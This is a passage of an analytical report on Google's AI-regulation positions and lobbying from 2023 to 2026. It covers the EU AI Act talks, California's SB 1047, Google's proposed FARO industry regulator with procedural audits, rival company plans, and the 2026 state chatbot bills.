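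Google argued, as before, that duties should depend on how AI is used. European start-ups such as Mistral AI had another reason to oppose duties on developers, because compliance would be expensive and large American companies could afford it more easily. Bareis replied that exempting developers would move the costs to thousands of public agencies and small firms that adapt their models. Each product still needs testing when developers have duties, but part of the work then falls to developers, who are able to do it.

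France, Germany and Italy sided with the start-ups, and the talks stalled on 10 November. The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody could enforce it.

### What the lobbying records contain

Much of what outsiders know about the companies' part in this comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In February 2023 the group published *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, which accused US technology companies of weakening the Act. Later that year, in *Byte by byte*, it counted meetings and also published position papers that it had obtained from the Swedish government under freedom of information law.

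The group counted the Parliament's meetings using data that the website Parltrack had collected on 12 October 2023. It selected meetings whose descriptions mentioned AI and used public information to sort the lobbyists by type. Members had registered 277 such meetings that year, 185 of them with companies or trade associations. Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* gives the share as 66%, up from 56% in 2019–22. Of 97 meetings with senior Commission officials, 84 (86%) were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

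These figures cover all industry, including small European companies. The group found that Google itself had ten meetings on AI with commissioners or their close staff, more than any other company and nearly as many as all civil society groups combined. Google was also among the three organisations that met members of the Parliament most often.

The meeting counts are good evidence of unequal access, but they don't prove influence. A short courtesy call and a long argument over wording each count as one meeting, and little of what lobbyists discussed with members is on the public record. The Parliament also adopted duties for foundation models after the busiest months of lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory replies that the companies had already defeated a stricter plan to treat such models as high-risk. That may be true, but right-wing members also opposed the plan for their own reasons,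 and counting meetings can't separate the two causes.

Google's position papers are more useful because they record what it asked for. In early September 2023 it wrote to EU member states that the AI Act should cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". It wanted to limit transparency rules to deepfakes, which would have left out chatbot text. It called the copyright disclosure "unnecessary and difficult to implement" and objected to reporting environmental impact.

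In October, negotiators considered a special tier for "very capable" models, with regular checks by outside auditors. Google urged them to reject it, comparing the idea to studying how a factory makes a car instead of crash-testing it. The comparison is somewhat persuasive against rules that sort models by how developers train them, but much less so against outside audits, because regulators crash-test cars without knowing where each buyer will drive.

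Other companies made requests that shouldn't be attributed to Google. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that weren't on the market. Meta sent governments a 134-page table of the draft law with its own suggested wording.

Vranken charges that technology companies called for regulation in public while in private they "fiercely resisted any form of regulation of foundation models". This is only partly fair to Google. It had argued for application-focused rules since at least 2020, and in June 2023 it publicly opposed "upstream rules" in its filing to the US government. A reader of those documents could have predicted most of its September paper. Google also did not oppose every form of regulation. It accepted duties for the most capable models in high-risk uses, though these would not have covered most of what people do with a chatbot.

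The charge has more substance on two points. In May, Google told governments to consider extra oversight above capability thresholds, and five months later it asked the EU to reject a tier built on that idea. Google had only said "consider", and it may have disliked only this version, but a reader of the white paper would not have expected such flat opposition. Google had also promised publishers "choice and control" over their work, which a newspaper can hardly exercise if it can't find out whether a developer used its articles.

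### What the Act required

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, the EU formally adopted it in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. These duties apply to the developer, which the Act calls the provider, however the model is later used. The developer must keep technical documentation, including an estimate of energy use, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used in training. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are among the most powerful.

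The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can add other models to the category. Developers must test these models, including by simulated attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers that break the rules can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

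The Act contains the separate tier and the copyright summary, both of which Google had opposed. It does not make the regular outside audits that negotiators had discussed in October a general requirement, and developers may do much of the testing themselves. Until technical standards are ready, developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The argument over the code's contents began in 2024.

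The Act treats software that scores individuals for credit as high-risk. If a company builds a loan-scoring tool on another developer's model, most of the high-risk duties fall on the company and some on the bank that uses the tool. That developer has to explain to the company what the model can and can't do, but doesn't have to hand over the training data.

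## Google's positions from 2024 to 2026

While Congress debated AI without passing a general law, state legislatures began writing their own. In June 2024 Walker published seven principles for AI regulation, and Google endorsed five bills in Congress. Most of the principles came from the 2023 papers: support innovation, keep copyright law open to AI training, fill gaps in existing law, rely on existing agencies with one technical agency as their hub, and align rules across borders. Walker also told lawmakers to "focus on outputs", meaning they should judge what an AI system produces and let developers decide how to build it.

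In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules. Google objected to the bill, as did Meta and OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it sorted models by size regardless of how people used them.

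Google spent more on lobbying in California that year than in the previous 20 years combined, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025). The company was also fighting proposals on local news funding and browser privacy, so it is unclear how much of the total went toward SB 1047.

### Washington and Brussels in 2025

In March 2025 Google sent comments to the White House, which was preparing an AI Action Plan. In its summary of the comments, Google asked the federal government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", meaning that federal law would override state laws on the subject. A single national rule would save developers trouble, because they can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. But Congress had passed no law on frontier models that could replace state rules. In the summary,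 Google proposed that government and industry develop "protocols and benchmarks" for frontier risks together, but it proposed no new duties for developers.

Google wanted copyright policies that "preserve access to data for fair learning", which in practice means letting developers train on published work without a licence. The summary did not mention the "choice and control" that Google had promised publishers in 2023.

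Google's position on export controls had shifted too. In 2023 it had asked for new controls on particular AI software and on entities that support dangerous research. Now it wanted controls that protect national security and also "enable America to export and provide AI services in foreign markets". The likely reason is a rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and how much computing capacity American cloud companies could place abroad. Google sells cloud computing worldwide, and in its full filing it complained about the burden on such companies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

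Limits on selling the best chips to China were still in force in July 2026, when *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported suspicions that a Chinese developer had evaded them. The government has also tried controlling software, which is closer to Google's 2023 idea. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. Officials lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. Google's main policy paper of 2026 has no section on export controls, although the Fable 5 episode showed how bluntly a government can use them against a general-purpose model.

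By July 2025, the debate in Europe had moved from the AI Act itself to its code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Google announced that month that it would sign the code, unlike Meta, which refused. Walker warned at the same time that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development and use of AI. He objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and demands that might expose trade secrets.

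Critics thought the companies had already got much of what they wanted. That spring, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, complained that large developers had dedicated workshops with the experts drafting the code, while civil society groups had far less chance to take part. They also objected that successive drafts had made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights. It is fair to consult developers closely about technical duties that only they will carry out, but that doesn't explain why they should have more say than anyone else over which risks to people's rights count.

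### A regulator for frontier models

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, recommends creating a private body for the most capable models, the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). AI companies would fund it, a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise it, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Google bases the proposal partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The paper also links to an earlier article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that recommended the same kind of organisation.

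Walker argued for a private body in a podcast interview, Frazier and Walker's *Scaling Laws* (2026). Models advance every few months, while a law may go unchanged for years. A private body could also pay computer scientists market rates. That is a serious advantage, since Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets agencies offer.

A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would become a member of FARO. Google regards this threshold as a stopgap because a model's size doesn't determine how dangerous it is. It wants NIST or FARO to promptly replace the threshold with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tools.

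The company would then publish its own framework, setting out levels of risk and what the company will do at each, how it protects its unreleased models from theft, how it will respond to a serious incident, and who inside the company is in charge. Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, the company would attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.

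Once a year, an independent auditor would check whether the company had followed its own published process, but not whether its model was safe. Google calls this a procedural audit. For example, if the company's framework said it would hold back any model scoring above 60 on a test of biological knowledge, the auditor would check whether the company ran the test and respected the limit, but not whether 60 was a sensible limit. A company with a lax framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a strict framework. The auditor would still catch a company that skipped its own tests to meet a launch date, which is a fairly likely failure under commercial pressure.

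Google adds three protections for the companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents. The company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before the report became final. The final report would go to FARO confidentially, so outsiders would see the framework but not the auditor's findings on it. Substantive audits could test whether the models themselves met technical standards, but only after FARO had validated those standards.

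Google had argued against outside audits in Brussels by contrasting a visit to a car factory with a crash test of the car. By that comparison, a procedural audit is much closer to the factory visit. Google can reasonably reply that nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent of the crash test for AI, but the Europeans could have offered the same excuse.

### How binding would it be?

Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the audits as "voluntary", but the white paper compares FARO to bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members". Walker's comparisons on the podcast included both FINRA, which brokers can't ignore, and a "good housekeeping seal of approval", which a manufacturer can do without. Google's list of precedents also includes the American Medical Association, a voluntary society that doesn't license American doctors,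 since state boards do that.

Google may mean that audits should start as voluntary and become compulsory. The paper's wording fits that reading, since labs "could" hire auditors now and "could be required" to undergo substantive audits later. But the paper gives no date or trigger for the change. It also specifies no fine for a false attestation and gives FARO no explicit power to stop a release. The 2023 white paper did propose "proportionate penalties" for high-risk systems that broke the rules. Thomas, who supports this kind of regulator, calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals so far.

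FINRA's record is mixed. It has the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". Kahn cites SLCG, a consultancy that advises law firms in securities cases, which thought at least 13 brokerages deserved the label in the first year, when FINRA applied it to none. A former FINRA enforcement chief has said that some large brokerages find occasional fines cheaper than compliance. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, concludes from financial regulation that organisations like FINRA can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

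The law may also make FARO slower than Walker advertises. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a case in which a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Thomas notes that a private body's rules can't take effect without government approval. FARO would probably still move faster than a department writing rules by itself, though every safeguard against industry capture would slow it down.

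### The plans that followed

According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a related proposal on 14 July. It went further than Google's paper in that the new body would test the models itself. Companies would submit them at least 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests were shown to work, the government could make them a condition of distributing a model in the United States. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs research at a safety non-profit, understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules.

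That same month, the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, which would put the SEC in charge of supervision. Officials circulated a draft executive order for such a body, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

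*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares Google's plan with those of its rivals. Anthropic wants a new agency that can test frontier models and block a release if the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic also gives more detail on keeping auditors independent, for example by assigning them at random so that a company can't pick a lenient one. OpenAI would build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing testing centre, but leaves open whether the centre could halt a release. OpenAI would also make independent audits part of every state law.

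OpenAI and Google have partly reversed their positions since 2023, when OpenAI proposed licences and Google relied on NIST. OpenAI now wants to strengthen a centre within NIST, while Google wants the new body.

Google has also softened its language on state laws. The June paper says the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on matters of national security, and Google notes that it has supported state laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports. Pielemeier and colleagues find no explicit position on preemption in the paper. Anthropic takes a clearer position, opposing federal override of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

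### Existing law for everything else

FARO develops the May 2023 paper's brief suggestion of thresholds for extra oversight. Google's advice on less capable models and everyday products has hardly changed. Google says that anything illegal without AI is illegal with AI, and that lawmakers should amend existing rules where they find gaps.

The developer of the model underlying the loan-scoring tool might now belong to FARO and pass its audits every year. But Google's capability test concerns cyberattacks and weapons-related risks, so FARO would probably never check whether the model had learned to associate certain neighbourhoods with unpaid debts. The bank would still be responsible for that under discrimination law.

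*Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) mainly criticises this division. Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, argues that Google reserves new institutions for dramatic threats and treats gradual harms as familiar. Existing law works best when an identifiable institution does a specific thing to a specific person. But a chatbot that summarises a local newspaper's reporting may reduce the paper's readership and advertising without clearly copying any one article. An employer may use software to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals without any single decision looking unlawful.

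Google maintains that training on public web pages is fair use, but says responsible developers should let publishers and other site owners opt out through a simple machine-readable tag. That goes some way towards the "choice and control" it promised in 2023. Google also pays for some material that isn't public and is trying out partnerships with websites whose content improves its AI answers. Gondwe replies that a large media company has lawyers and engineers to use these options, while a freelance journalist may never learn that a developer has taken their work. This argument is convincing for people in that position, and an opt-out also does little for work that a developer has already used.

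Gondwe slightly understates how much new law Google's plan includes. Google wants Congress to require machine-readable watermarks or similar marks of origin for AI-generated media, and to set rules for children's use of chatbots. It also supports making a pledge that data centres will pay for the energy and infrastructure they need part of federal law. Gondwe is concerned about who will measure the local costs and enforce that pledge, since Google presents a grid expansion that its own business needs as a national project.

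Google hopes other governments will automatically accept models that FARO has verified, which would spare companies repeated tests and help countries with few specialists. Gondwe fears that those countries would inherit an American list of risks, with little attention to how well models perform in local languages or to weak protections for workers.

Gondwe accepts that regulators need industry's knowledge but asks for safeguards against industry control: a public-interest majority on FARO's board, funding fixed by law and administered independently, public summaries of the audits, and limits on staff moving between FARO and the companies. FINRA's board is a precedent for the public-interest majority, with 12 public governors and 10 from industry by Thomas's count. Google could accept such a majority without giving up anything essential to its plan. As the paper is written, the board would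 weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", and companies might hold most of the seats.

### The state chatbot bills

Google asks for some of its most specific rules on chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 state chatbot bills in 2026, of which governors signed 16.

In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed. They would generally make a chatbot remind people regularly that it isn't human and prevent it from encouraging suicidal thoughts, with further rules for minors, such as a ban on sexual content. But the six bills differed from Oregon's law in ways that favoured companies:

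- **Chatbots inside other services.** Every bill except Georgia's exempted a chatbot housed within another service. This could let out Google and Meta, which put chatbots into products people already use, while a company whose main product is a chatbot would have to comply.
- **Lawsuits.** The bills limited how victims could take companies to court. Under the strictest, only the state attorney general could enforce the rules, so a family whose child had come to harm could not sue under them.
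- **Knowledge of age.** The rules for minors depended on what the company knew. In Hawaii it needed "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's bill covered only minors who held an account.

Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in shaping the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, had not seen any model bill but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when working with lawmakers. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accused the industry of supplying full bill texts and using proxy groups to imitate local support.

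The shared wording makes some coordination likely, and Google plainly worked on at least one text, but this doesn't prove that it wrote the original. The industry also has a reasonable objection about age. Bagchi's group warned that the wording of Hawaii's bill could itself force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users' behaviour. This privacy concern doesn't explain the exemption for chatbots inside other services, because children who talk to those chatbots need the same protection.

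*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had chatbot laws by June, including Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska. Lawmakers may have changed the exemptions before passing these laws. In March, amendments to remove the exemptions were already under discussion in Colorado.

In its June paper, Google proposes stronger protections than the bills in some respects. Federal law would require companies to take reasonable measures against sexual or romantic content, claims that the chatbot is a person, and emotional dependency in children. Companies could not use unpredictable rewards to keep children coming back. When someone raised suicide or self-harm, the chatbot would pause and show a page of crisis resources. The paper contains no exemption for chatbots inside other services, which is hard to reconcile with Google's support for state bills that include one. It also does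 not specify who could enforce the rules, including whether families should be able to sue.
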